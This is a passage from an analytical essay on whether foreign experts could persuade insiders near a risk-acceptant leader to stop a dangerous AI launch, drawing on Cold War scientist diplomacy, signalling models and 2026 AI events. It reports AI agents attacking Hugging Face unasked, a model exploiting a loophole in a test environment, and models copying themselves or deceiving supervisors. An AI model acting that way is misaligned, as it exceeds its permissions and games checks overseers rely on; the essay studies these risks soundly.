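The more cautious view fits the evidence better. The Americans very probably changed some Soviet scientists' minds, and the list of observers in December 1967 makes it likely that officials heard the argument. But nobody has shown that Brezhnev and Kosygin would otherwise have refused the treaty. They already had reasons to want it, and the scientists may have given them another.

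The case is also weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed, since people study it because it seems to have worked. At the 1967 meeting the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. Even the ABM Treaty did not stop the arms race, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing for more than a decade afterward.

For the third premise, though, it is enough that scientists from a hostile country explained an unfamiliar danger to well-connected insiders in a closed state, and that some of those insiders came to accept it. This took years of repeated contact, and an AI project might not leave that much time.

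### Why a closed state can change quickly

*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) compares the Soviet Union before and after 1989, when its political system began to open up. Under the old system, foreign scientists and their Soviet allies struggled to be heard, but once they had persuaded the top leaders, few people could block the policy. After 1989 they could promote their ideas much more freely but had less success getting the government to act on them.

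The old Soviet system was certainly hard to enter. According to Evangelista's notes on Central Committee files, the British physicist Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, wrote on 5 January 1960 to propose a meeting in Geneva to help resolve technical disagreements over a nuclear test ban. Three weeks later, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences asked the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation. The request came before the party's Secretariat on 23 February, seven weeks after Rotblat's letter.

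The closed Soviet system had the advantage of speed in adopting another proposal, a halt to nuclear testing, in the 1980s. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, recall that Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, five months after he took power. A year later the US House of Representatives passed a measure to halt all but the smallest American tests, provided the Soviet Union did the same. Supporters needed another six years to win over the Senate, and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992.

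This paradox is discouraging for anyone hoping to restrain a risk-acceptant leader. A centralised state changes quickly when outsiders persuade its leader, but the insider strategy is meant for leaders they cannot persuade. If such a leader can overrule everyone else, convincing a dozen scientists may have no effect.

A leader can also reverse his own decision quickly. Khrushchev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests in March 1958 and resumed testing at the end of September.

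The paradox is more encouraging for countries where power is dispersed. Evangelista asked how outsiders get a government to adopt a new policy, which is difficult when many people can block it. But the insider strategy is usually meant to stop something. When a president needs money from a legislature and cooperation from several agencies, insiders have more chances to block a project, so they might succeed with far less agreement than a test ban required.

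### Malenkov's speech and the scientists' warning, 1954

Soviet leaders were arguing about nuclear danger before Pugwash existed. On 12 March 1954 Premier Georgy Malenkov said in a speech that a new world war with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilisation. Stalin had died a year earlier, and Malenkov was competing with Khrushchev to lead the country.

A group of leading nuclear scientists, including Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, soon gave him technical support. In a draft article on President Eisenhower's proposals for atomic energy, they warned that about a hundred large hydrogen bombs could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The minister in charge of nuclear weapons sent the draft to Malenkov, Khrushchev and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, on 1 April, as the historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb*. The government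 kept the draft secret.

Malenkov gave the speech almost three weeks before the minister sent the article, so the article cannot explain it, although the scientists may have told him the same thing in private. Party doctrine held that a world war would destroy capitalism, and saying that it would also destroy socialism sounded defeatist. By the end of April Malenkov had publicly returned to the official line. His rivals Khrushchev and Molotov used the speech against him, along with other complaints, at a Central Committee meeting in January 1955, and he lost the premiership in February.

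Khrushchev probably knew about the danger. The minister had sent him the same warning, and he later told an Egyptian journalist that he could not sleep for several days after his first full briefing on nuclear weapons in 1953. In February 1956, after he had sidelined Malenkov, he told a party congress that war was no longer inevitable.

Malenkov was cautious about nuclear war, and the insiders around him punished him for saying so in public. This is an awkward precedent for the insider strategy, because Khrushchev seems to have been frightened himself and still found it useful to attack Malenkov for his fear. An official who privately dreads an AI launch could likewise attack a president who wants to cancel it.

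### Khrushchev and Sakharov, 1958 and 1961

Khrushchev is a better example of a risk-acceptant leader because he later gambled over Berlin and Cuba. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, tried several times to influence Khrushchev's policy on nuclear testing.

Sakharov was worried about the health effects of radioactive fallout, and Lüscher's chapter credits him with helping to bring about the halt to Soviet tests in March 1958. But the halt also suited Khrushchev, because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to start one. He could put the Americans under pressure while giving up little. When Khrushchev decided to resume testing that autumn, Sakharov persuaded Kurchatov to fly to Yalta and argue against it, but Khrushchev refused to change his mind.

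By November the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had all stopped testing, and none resumed for almost three years. In July 1961, during a new crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told a meeting of leaders and nuclear scientists that Soviet tests would start again. Sakharov passed him a note saying this would help the United States and endanger the test ban negotiations. Khrushchev answered over dinner with a long speech in front of everyone. According to Sakharov's memoirs, Khrushchev said scientists should leave politics to the politicians, and that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

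The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September. Sakharov kept working, and at the end of October the country exploded the most powerful bomb in history, which he had helped to design.

Sakharov's influence on nuclear testing depended on what Khrushchev already wanted. In 1958 Khrushchev could use a halt to testing as propaganda, so Sakharov could help a leader who was already inclined to stop. In 1961 Khrushchev wanted to look strong over Berlin, and Sakharov could not restrain him, though he was still as close to indispensable as any Soviet scientist.

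Sakharov was an insider giving his own advice, so this case does not show whether foreigners can deliver a warning, but it does suggest that a delivered warning might achieve little. Testing was also a much smaller risk than a nuclear war or the launch of an uncontrollable AI, and perhaps more scientists would have objected, or refused to work, if they had thought the tests might kill them. But Sakharov objected alone, and the colleagues who heard Khrushchev's answer had seen how he responded to an objection.

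The negotiations continued, and in August 1963 the three countries agreed to stop all tests except underground ones. Sachse gives Pugwash some of the credit for maintaining contacts during those years. By 1963 Khrushchev had also come close to nuclear war over Cuba and had a better reason to want an agreement.

### Gorbachev and Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to use weapons in space to defend the United States against missiles. Critics called it Star Wars. The Soviet Union could have tried to build its own version, and some people there wanted to. According to von Hippel and his co-authors, a senior figure in the Soviet missile industry had proposed putting interceptors in orbit before Reagan's announcement.

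Soviet leaders had asked the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to help review such proposals because he had worked on high-powered lasers. The reviews showed how limited and vulnerable the systems would be. After Reagan's announcement, Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists to study arms control and talk to their American counterparts. Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, led several studies for the committee, which recommended against copying SDI because the Soviet Union could defeat an American system much more cheaply with countermeasures.

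Velikhov and Sagdeev had learned a good deal from senior American physicists, including Richard Garwin and Wolfgang Panofsky, who had advised the US government on nuclear weapons. The Soviet committee wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they still opposed missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it wanted to strengthen the ABM Treaty, and the two groups then exchanged a series of visits.

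In December 1984 the Central Committee invited Velikhov to join Gorbachev on a trip to Britain. He became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who took over as leader of the Soviet Union three months later. The Americans had spent years talking to people who might one day have influence, but no foreigner could have planned for one of them to know the next leader.

The Soviet Union did not build a full-scale copy of SDI. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran took part in these events, and Evangelista drew partly on interviews with Velikhov, so their accounts may give the scientists too much credit. Gorbachev also had a failing economy and wanted to spend less on weapons. He was willing to take huge political risks at home but was cautious about nuclear war.

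Gorbachev did not immediately follow all of the scientists' reasoning. They argued that cheap countermeasures could defeat SDI, which gave him little reason to fear it. Yet at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he let a sweeping disarmament deal collapse because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory. Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, argued at a Moscow forum the following February that arms reductions should not depend on SDI. Two weeks later Gorbachev separated the issue of medium-range missiles from SDI. Sakharov now had a leader willing to listen to him, but other advisers wanted the same change, so his influence on the decision is uncertain.

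Velikhov and his colleagues may have helped Gorbachev most in arguments with other insiders. Weapons designers and generals could claim that only they understood the technology, and he needed his own experts to answer them. If so, the American physicists who had taught Velikhov's group strengthened a cautious leader against insiders who wanted a new weapon, whereas the insider strategy is meant to strengthen cautious insiders against a risk-acceptant leader.

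The missile-defence treaty looks similar, although the evidence is weaker. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an agreement, the Soviet military was divided, and scientists supplied a respectable reason to give up a system that worked badly. None of these cases shows outsiders persuading Soviet insiders to stop a leader who was determined to go ahead.

The type of argument may also have mattered. In 1954 the scientists warned that a war could end life on Earth, and Malenkov's rivals denounced the same idea as defeatism. In the 1980s scientists argued that an expensive weapon would not work and that a cheap response would be enough, which a leader could accept without admitting to fear. Similarly, the leader in the hypothetical AI gamble ignored the danger of an escape but gave up once the chance of winning looked small. With so few cases, and different leaders in each, it is impossible to tell how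 much of the difference came from the argument and how much from the leader.

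## Whether insiders would believe a rival's warning about uncontrollable AI

The fourth premise is that insiders would believe a rival's warning that advanced AI might escape control, despite an obvious reason to doubt it: a rival would like its competitor to slow down whether or not the danger is real. Insiders would also have much less to check than the Soviet scientists who heard the American case against missile defences and could check the arithmetic themselves.

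### Cheap talk and costly signals

A message is cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, is not bound by it, and the receiver cannot verify it. The sender can lie without penalty, but may still choose to tell the truth. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much such a message can convey. In their model, a well-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender can tell the truth and expect to be believed if the two want the same thing, but the receiver learns nothing if their interests are directly opposed. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare traces this difference back to the strategist Thomas Schelling in 1960.

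Rival states are somewhere in between. Neither wants an escaped AI on the loose, but each would like the other to slow down even if the danger is small. Suppose the danger could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and an insider who knew the value would delay the project by that fraction of a year. The foreign sender knows it, and always wants a delay that is longer by b. If each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the delay it wants and the delay it gets, the sender can credibly distinguish N levels of danger only if

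2N(N − 1)b < 1.

If b is 0.1, or about five weeks, N cannot be more than 2. The sender can tell the insider only whether the danger is above or below 0.3, and the insider responds with a delay of about eight months if it is above and about two if it is below. On any finer scale, the sender would be tempted to exaggerate. Once b reaches three months, the insider should ignore the sender. A government racing for a lasting advantage would surely like its rival to lose more than three extra months, so words alone are unlikely to achieve much.

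A costly signal is an action that a sender would be unlikely to take if its message were false. For example, a state might halt its own most advanced AI project. A state that really expects the system to escape loses little by stopping, while one that is bluffing gives up a real chance of winning. A liar has to lose more than an honest sender would, so spending a lot of money on a warning is not enough to make it credible.

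### How far evidence should move an insider

Suppose an insider gives the danger a 10 per cent chance of being real. Let r be the chance that a piece of evidence would appear if the danger is real, and f the chance that it would appear if the danger is not. After seeing the evidence, the insider should believe in the danger with probability

0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9f).

The rival would send a warning whether or not the danger is real, so r and f are both 1 and the insider's belief that the danger is real stays at 10 per cent. Suppose the rival also describes an experiment that the insider's own engineers can repeat, and that it succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 10 per cent if it is not. If it succeeds, the insider's belief rises to 50 per cent.

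The table adds some other hypothetical cases.

| Evidence | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Insider's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning the rival would send anyway | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| A success that the rival picked from 20 secret attempts | about 100% | 88% | 11% |
| Proof that the rival's experts sincerely believe the warning | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| One success in the insider's own laboratory | 90% | 10% | 50% |
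| Two independent successes there | 81% | 1% | 90% |

The second row shows why the insider's engineers need to run the experiment themselves. If a foreign laboratory tries 20 experiments and publishes only the most alarming result, that result will usually look worrying even if there is no danger.

Costly signals can prove that the sender is sincere, but sincere experts can be wrong. Even so, the 20 per cent belief in the third row might be enough to turn an insider against the project. In the earlier worked gamble, an insider who saw a 30 per cent chance of dominance wanted to cancel the project once the chance of losing control passed 6 per cent. If the AI has a 40 per cent chance of escaping control when the danger is real and none otherwise, an insider who thinks the danger is 10 per cent likely to be real sees a 4 per cent chance of losing control and supports the project. At 20 per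 cent, the chance of losing control rises to 8 per cent, and the insider opposes it.

The experiment could also fail, which would lower the insider's belief to about 1 per cent and make the rival's warning backfire. A rival who did not believe in the danger would be foolish to offer such a test, so the offer is a modest sign of sincerity. Repeating the experiment helps less if both runs share a flaw, such as instructions that push the AI into misbehaving.

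### The calls for a slower pace in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited AI's increasing role in building its successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer, and an attack on Hugging Face in July by OpenAI's agents, which no one had asked them to carry out. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet. Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, replied that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also endorsed the essay.

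Amodei's warning came with demands aimed at China. In his essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He expected these measures to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. The Chinese newspaper Global Times quoted that sentence in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), along with Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation on pacing while calling for restrictions on the country.

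Global Times is a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's AI and preserving American dominance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was milder, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI.

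A longer article, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), examined possible commercial motives for the essay, which appeared the day after Anthropic's plans to sell shares, reportedly to raise 100 billion dollars, became public. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. Liu Dian of Fudan University thought compulsory tests and audits would burden smaller competitors more than the leading companies.

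The same article proposed judging whether a company really believed in slowing down by whether it slowed down itself. It noted that Anthropic had agreed to spend more than 100 billion dollars with Amazon over ten years and had signed other large computing deals, and that OpenAI had released a new model that month. Demanding a costly signal is reasonable, but this test of belief is too strict, because a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Amodei was mainly proposing a coordinated slowdown. However, a company that was only pretending to want a slowdown could make the same excuse.

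American politicians sent the opposite message. President Trump dismissed the warnings and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected any moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. The experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, thought that both sides wanted to contain China, although the disagreement might have suggested to Chinese readers that the companies were not simply following a government plan. Readers who see containment in both a call to slow down and a refusal to do so will learn nothing from either.

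These articles show what the party wanted readers to hear, which may differ from what insiders believe in private. Not all of the coverage was hostile. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated the opening of a Global Times report from 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay. The passage relayed three Anthropic researchers' fears that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and it did not attack their motives. That same week another researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Giving up a job is stronger evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay, and Coxon's warning did not include a request for chip controls. Still, it would be unwise to read much into one short news item.

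*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) offers better evidence about insiders. Irene Zhang, who writes for the newsletter ChinaTalk, thinks political analysts in Beijing look to balance sheets and polls to explain American behaviour, and so miss how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. At a conference in Seoul that summer, she explained Amodei's outlook to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. She told him that Amodei believes in democracy and expects AI to bring enormous power, so he wants democracies to have it first. The man found this almost too simple to be true.

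Chinese technologists used to assume that they shared an outlook with their American counterparts. Now, in Zhang's account, many are furious because they have concluded that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. In a widely read blog post on 13 September, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Liu is close to the sort of insider the strategy would need. He objected to Anthropic's power, so even proof that its executives were sincere would not have reassured him.

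The warning also met distrust in the United States. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were trying to shape the rules in their own favour, and Global Times readily quoted him. American officials would also have reason to suspect a Chinese warning. In September, China published a new AI safety framework that raised the question of AI outgrowing human control, and it released an English version at the same time. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) took this as a sign that Beijing was addressing the West.

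### Experiments, incident reports and restraint

An American team that wanted to convince Chinese engineers could run its experiment on a Chinese model. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. If the Americans published their instructions, scoring method and results, a laboratory in Beijing could repeat the experiment without having to trust them or reveal any secrets.

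Some of the evidence already comes from Chinese companies and their models. Thorbecke cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". She also reports that an American company, Frontier Security, found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had exploited a loophole in the closed environment used for a cybersecurity test. Moonshot can investigate that finding itself. But the finding would show much less about a far stronger system, and the engineers might simply close the loophole and carry on.

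Joint testing could keep laboratories from reporting only the best of 20 attempts, if two of them agreed in advance on the test and on what would count as failure, then published whatever happened. But testing the most advanced models would reveal what they can do, and perhaps how to attack them. Amodei has promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access to Anthropic as its employees have. That would reassure Chinese officials only if they trusted the evaluators, and it is hard to imagine Anthropic admitting Chinese evaluators while Amodei, its chief executive, wants to keep chips out of China.

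Reports of real accidents are easier to believe because they embarrass the sender. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent an attack by its own agents. An insider abroad could still conclude that OpenAI is careless rather than that AI is hard to control. A report with enough technical detail to reproduce the failure would counter that conclusion better than a public apology.

The Trump–Xi summit in September produced a new channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke points out that such channels do not always work, as when Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. The new channel also works only after something has gone wrong. Because it runs between governments, a risk-acceptant leader might be able to keep the reports from the people they would alarm most. Thorbecke would also like companies and researchers to exchange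 information directly.

A rival that stops its own project gives evidence both that it believes its warning and that it may hold back. The other methods, such as an experiment, cannot show the second. That evidence matters because, in Tan's model of the race, even a frightened official gains nothing by waiting if the rival will launch a dangerous system anyway.

The restraint must set the company back noticeably. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of two measures that Anthropic announced in November. One was an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next. If the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The other was a six-week delay to one training run, which would put off dangerous capabilities by only two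 or three days, or perhaps slightly more. Either a sincere company or one that wanted good publicity might accept such small setbacks.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China". The United States would then try to negotiate an international slowdown, and would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Such a pause would be hard to dismiss as publicity, but suspicious insiders could still attribute it to a shortage of electricity or a technical setback, and would want to see inside the data centres. A private company cannot send this signal on behalf of its country, because a Chinese general would have little reason to feel reassured if Anthropic stopped while its American competitors continued.

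### Sharing locks for nuclear warheads

A state can also show that its warning about accidents is sincere by helping its rival prevent them. If it only wanted the rival to slow down, it would have little reason to make the rival's project safer. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied American decisions about this kind of help in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). One technology he examined was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear warhead without the right code.

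The Kennedy administration let the Soviet Union know about these locks in the early 1960s. The idea was simple enough to explain in conversation or a public speech without revealing how American warheads worked. Soviet engineers could judge whether it made sense and build their own version, so they did not have to trust American hardware.

More complicated safety systems are harder to share. Experts learn much of the necessary knowledge by working together and cannot just write it down, and their conversations can easily stray into weapon design. According to Ding, sharing these systems therefore depends on trust between the two countries' technical experts. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons scientists visited one another's laboratories for years, and the United States shared advanced safety and security technology with Russia. It withheld comparable technology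 from China in the 1990s and later from Pakistan, where American scientists had weaker relationships.

David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch". An offer to install American monitoring software in a Chinese AI laboratory would probably meet the same objection, and Americans would be just as wary of Chinese software. Either side would find it easier to accept instructions for building its own safeguards.

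Ding's cases mostly concern whether the United States was willing to help, and provide less evidence about whether a frightened recipient would then restrain its leader. All the recipients had also already accepted that a stolen or unauthorised warhead would be a disaster. With AI, technical experts might have to agree about the danger before they could cooperate on preventing it.

Such cooperation needs relationships that are now weak even in the nuclear field. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but their rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met at the centre for an unofficial dialogue in July 2026. If governments wanted to share AI safety methods quickly, they would have few such groups to call on.

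### Why the nuclear warning was easier to believe

Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what an atomic bomb could do in August 1945, and from 1949 Soviet scientists could measure explosions of their own, so nobody had to take an enemy's word for it. There has been no AI equivalent of a test explosion. Amodei acknowledges that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. He fears what a more capable group of agents could do, so believing his warning requires accepting a forecast.

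Researchers also cannot fully demonstrate the danger without causing the disaster. Physicists could safely leave the desert after testing a bomb, but an experiment that proved beyond doubt that nobody could stop an AI system would leave the experimenters unable to stop it. Researchers can only show parts of the danger, such as a model copying itself or deceiving its supervisors inside a closed system, and argue that such behaviors would combine to make a system uncontrollable.

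Experts also disagree about how likely AI is to become uncontrollable, so an insider who dislikes the warning can find a distinguished scientist who puts the risk close to zero. By contrast, nuclear strategists argued about how likely a war was, but by the 1950s hardly any of them doubted that the bombs would work.

Many experts also think the AI problem can be solved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on developers' choices and is not fixed like a roll of the dice. In September he had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and his colleagues disagree, and think making the risk very small would take many years. A Chinese official who reads both will find that even the Americans who want to slow down disagree about how much time is needed.

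That disagreement might make the warning easier to act on. Insiders can ask for a year of safety work without telling the leader to give up the project for good. But a leader who wants to launch can announce after six months that the engineers have fixed the problem, and insiders who had called it fixable would find it awkward to object.

The nuclear comparison may itself put some people off. In July, the Global Times editorial *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026) discussed an American commentator's suggestion that the United States treats AI like nuclear weapons, while China treats it more like nuclear energy, as something to share and sell. The newspaper thought the analogy imprecise but useful, and objected that treating AI as a weapon makes another country's progress look like a loss. Nuclear energy may be the better comparison for a warning about loss of control. In the 1986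 Chernobyl accident, Soviet operators lost control of their own reactor, in part because its designers had not told them about a dangerous flaw.

### Whether a warning speeds up the race

An AI that could overpower every government would also be very valuable to any government that managed to control it, so warning insiders about the danger also draws their attention to the potential gain. In the worked gamble, the insider supports the project as long as the chance of losing control is less than a fifth of the chance of dominance. Suppose the insider starts with a 20 per cent chance of dominance, which sets the limit at 4 per cent, and a 3 per cent chance of losing control. A warning that raises the chance of losing control to 8 per cent turns the insider against the project. But if the same warning also convinces the insider that the chance of dominance is 50 per cent, the limit rises to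 10 per cent and the insider still supports the project.

In September, Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, publicly wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were discussing. According to Thorbecke, he suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". He acknowledged the need for balance, but his suggestion was close to the opposite of what Amodei wanted.

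The usual reply is that insiders already know how powerful AI is. Liu Shengyu writes kernels at DeepSeek, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips, and he expects AI to write them as well as he can within a year. He keeps working because other companies would carry on without him, and because he does not want Anthropic to win. A warning could hardly make him think AI is more powerful than he already does. But an American essay that proposed widening America's lead gave people like him another reason to race, which an experiment published without any demands would not have done.

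The reply is less convincing for generals and party officials who know little about AI. It is also hard to keep a warning from reaching the leader. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Yet Stalin made the Soviet bomb an overriding priority only after Hiroshima, though his physicists had understood for years what such a weapon could do. A risk-acceptant leader may need a more dramatic demonstration than scientists do, and an experiment meant to frighten the engineers could provide one.

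## How outside pressure on insiders can help or backfire

The fifth premise is that contact with outsiders does not weaken or endanger the insiders. Governments have tried to influence the people around a rival leader by warning them privately, promising them good treatment, threatening their wealth or safety, and having one country's officers reassure the other's. All four methods have a mixed record, and some of the people involved lost their careers or their lives.

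### A private warning: London and the German officers, 1938

A private warning is meant to convince insiders that the leader's gamble will fail, and to give them something to show hesitant colleagues. In 1938 a group of German officers asked Britain for such a warning.

Adolf Hitler told his senior commanders in November 1937 that he meant to take Austria and Czechoslovakia. The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, and the army's commander-in-chief, Werner von Fritsch, said they feared a war with Britain and France. Both lost their posts within three months, Blomberg because of his new wife's past and Fritsch on a false charge of homosexuality. Hitler took command of the armed forces himself and put Walther von Brauchitsch in charge of the army. He annexed Austria in March 1938 without a fight. At the end of May he ordered the army to be ready to attack Czechoslovakia by 1 October.

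General Ludwig Beck, chief of the army's General Staff, expected France and Britain to defend Czechoslovakia and Germany to lose. He had little sympathy for the Czechs and objected mainly to the risk. In July he urged the senior generals to resign together if Hitler insisted on war. Most of them accepted his military assessment when they met on 4 August, but Brauchitsch would not lead a joint protest, and Beck resigned alone later that month. He agreed to Hitler's request to keep the resignation secret for the time being, so it could not alarm anyone.

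Before he left, Beck wanted proof that he was right about Britain. He reportedly told Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, a conservative landowner, that he would put an end to the regime if Kleist brought back certain proof that Britain would fight. Kleist flew to London on 18 August. Winston Churchill, then out of office, gave him a letter predicting that an attack on Czechoslovakia would start another world war. But the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, thought the government should discount much of what Kleist said. Kleist reminded him of the Jacobites, exiles who had plotted at the French court to restore their king to the British throne.

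Other messengers followed. On 7 September Theodor Kordt, a diplomat at the German embassy, slipped into Downing Street by the garden entrance and asked the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, for a public declaration that Britain would fight, but Halifax did not promise one.

Meanwhile Hans Oster, a lieutenant colonel in military intelligence, was organising a coup. Beck's successor, Franz Halder, was to give the signal when Hitler ordered the attack. Erwin von Witzleben, who commanded the Berlin military district, would then occupy the government quarter while a raiding party stormed the Chancellery. The timing depended on Britain. Soldiers who would never turn on a successful leader might follow generals who were saving them from a war, but only if it looked hopeless.

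Chamberlain flew to Germany twice in September to negotiate. By 26 September war seemed close, and the Foreign Office announced that Britain would stand by France if Germany attacked. Two days later Halder went to Brauchitsch about launching the coup. Then Hitler agreed to a conference at Munich, where Britain, France and Italy gave him the Sudetenland, Czechoslovakia's mostly German-speaking borderland. Hitler had won the territory without fighting, which removed the plotters' reason for a coup.

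How close the plotters came to overthrowing Hitler is disputed. International Churchill Society (2015) describes a serious conspiracy that reached very high levels of the army, with Hjalmar Schacht, the head of the central bank, ready to lead a provisional government. On this account, only Chamberlain could have saved Hitler. 16 Beaver Group carries a more sceptical account, which questions historian Terry Parssinen's claim that the plot was meticulously planned. The plotters had not all agreed to kill Hitler, had not settled exactly when to strike, and had only vague plans for afterwards. On 28 September Brauchitsch refused to issue the order until he had talked to Hitler, and he was on his way to the Chancellery when he heard about Munich.

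The sceptics seem to have the stronger case. A commander who wants to speak to the dictator before overthrowing him cannot be relied on to go through with it. Much of the evidence also comes from survivors such as Halder, who had good reason after the war to present himself as a determined opponent of Hitler.

British firmness in August might not have produced a coup either. If it had frightened Hitler into backing down, the plotters would have lost their opportunity just as they did at Munich, though with a much better result for the Czechs. The coup required Hitler to hear the warning and order the attack anyway, as a risk-acceptant leader would, so in this respect 1938 is a fair test of the insider strategy. But the officers already feared the war and had come to London for a commitment, so a better explanation of the danger would not have helped them.

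Munich also made the cautious generals look foolish, because they had predicted disaster while Hitler predicted success. When he prepared to attack Poland in August 1939, they made no comparable effort to stop him.

### A promise of good treatment: the Vatican exchange, 1939–40

Insiders who expect to be ruined along with their leader have a reason to stay loyal. Outsiders can try to remove that reason by promising them good treatment.

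In the winter of 1939–40, with Germany at war with Britain and France, Oster and Beck asked what peace Britain would offer a Germany without Hitler. They also wanted assurance that the Allies would not attack during a coup. Josef Müller, a Munich lawyer, carried their messages to Rome, and Pope Pius XII passed them to the British envoy to the Vatican.

The British were wary, particularly because German intelligence officers posing as envoys of dissident generals had lured two British agents to Venlo, on the Dutch border, that November and kidnapped them. Even so, the British government indicated in guarded terms that it would negotiate with a new German government. In April 1940 the conspirators gave a report of the exchange to Halder, who showed it to Brauchitsch, who called it treason. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway a few days later.

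Britain's promise reached the people it was meant for but had no effect on them. They were now at war, and many officers who disliked Hitler still thought dealing with the enemy was worse. They also had no way to make Britain keep its word once Germany was in turmoil.

The conspirators' second request, an assurance that nobody would attack during a coup, may matter more for AI than their first. An engineer or minister who holds up a dangerous project similarly wants to know that the rival will not use the delay to pull ahead. A promise of asylum or a comfortable retirement would not provide that assurance.

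### Threats to wealth and safety: Belgrade, 1999

Outsiders threaten insiders so that the people who help carry out a leader's policy stand to lose from it. NATO tried this on the associates of Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, whose forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of the province of Kosovo. NATO bombed the country for 78 days from 24 March 1999, and its targets came to include factories owned by Milošević's friends and a Belgrade tower that housed his family's television stations. *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer 2001) cites a Newsweek report that Americans telephoned or faxed the factory owners to say that their factories would be hit within 24 hours. The European Union also barred about 360 of Milošević's associates from entering or doing business in its member states.

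The pressure apparently split Milošević's inner circle. According to a source close to the government, pro-war and anti-war camps had formed by the second week of May. The anti-war camp could not persuade Milošević directly, so it lobbied his wife. He accepted NATO's terms on 3 June.

Hosmer does not think lobbying by frightened associates was the main reason Milošević gave in, so the case is not a clear success for the insider strategy. He gives most weight to Milošević's fear that NATO would destroy the rest of Serbia's infrastructure if he refused the terms. Russia, whose support he had counted on, had already endorsed them. The public mood had changed too. In March, giving up Kosovo without a fight might have driven Milošević from office, but by June people were tired enough of the bombing for him to concede safely. Hosmer describes him as fond of gambling but guided almost entirely by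 what would keep him in power, so threats could still influence him.

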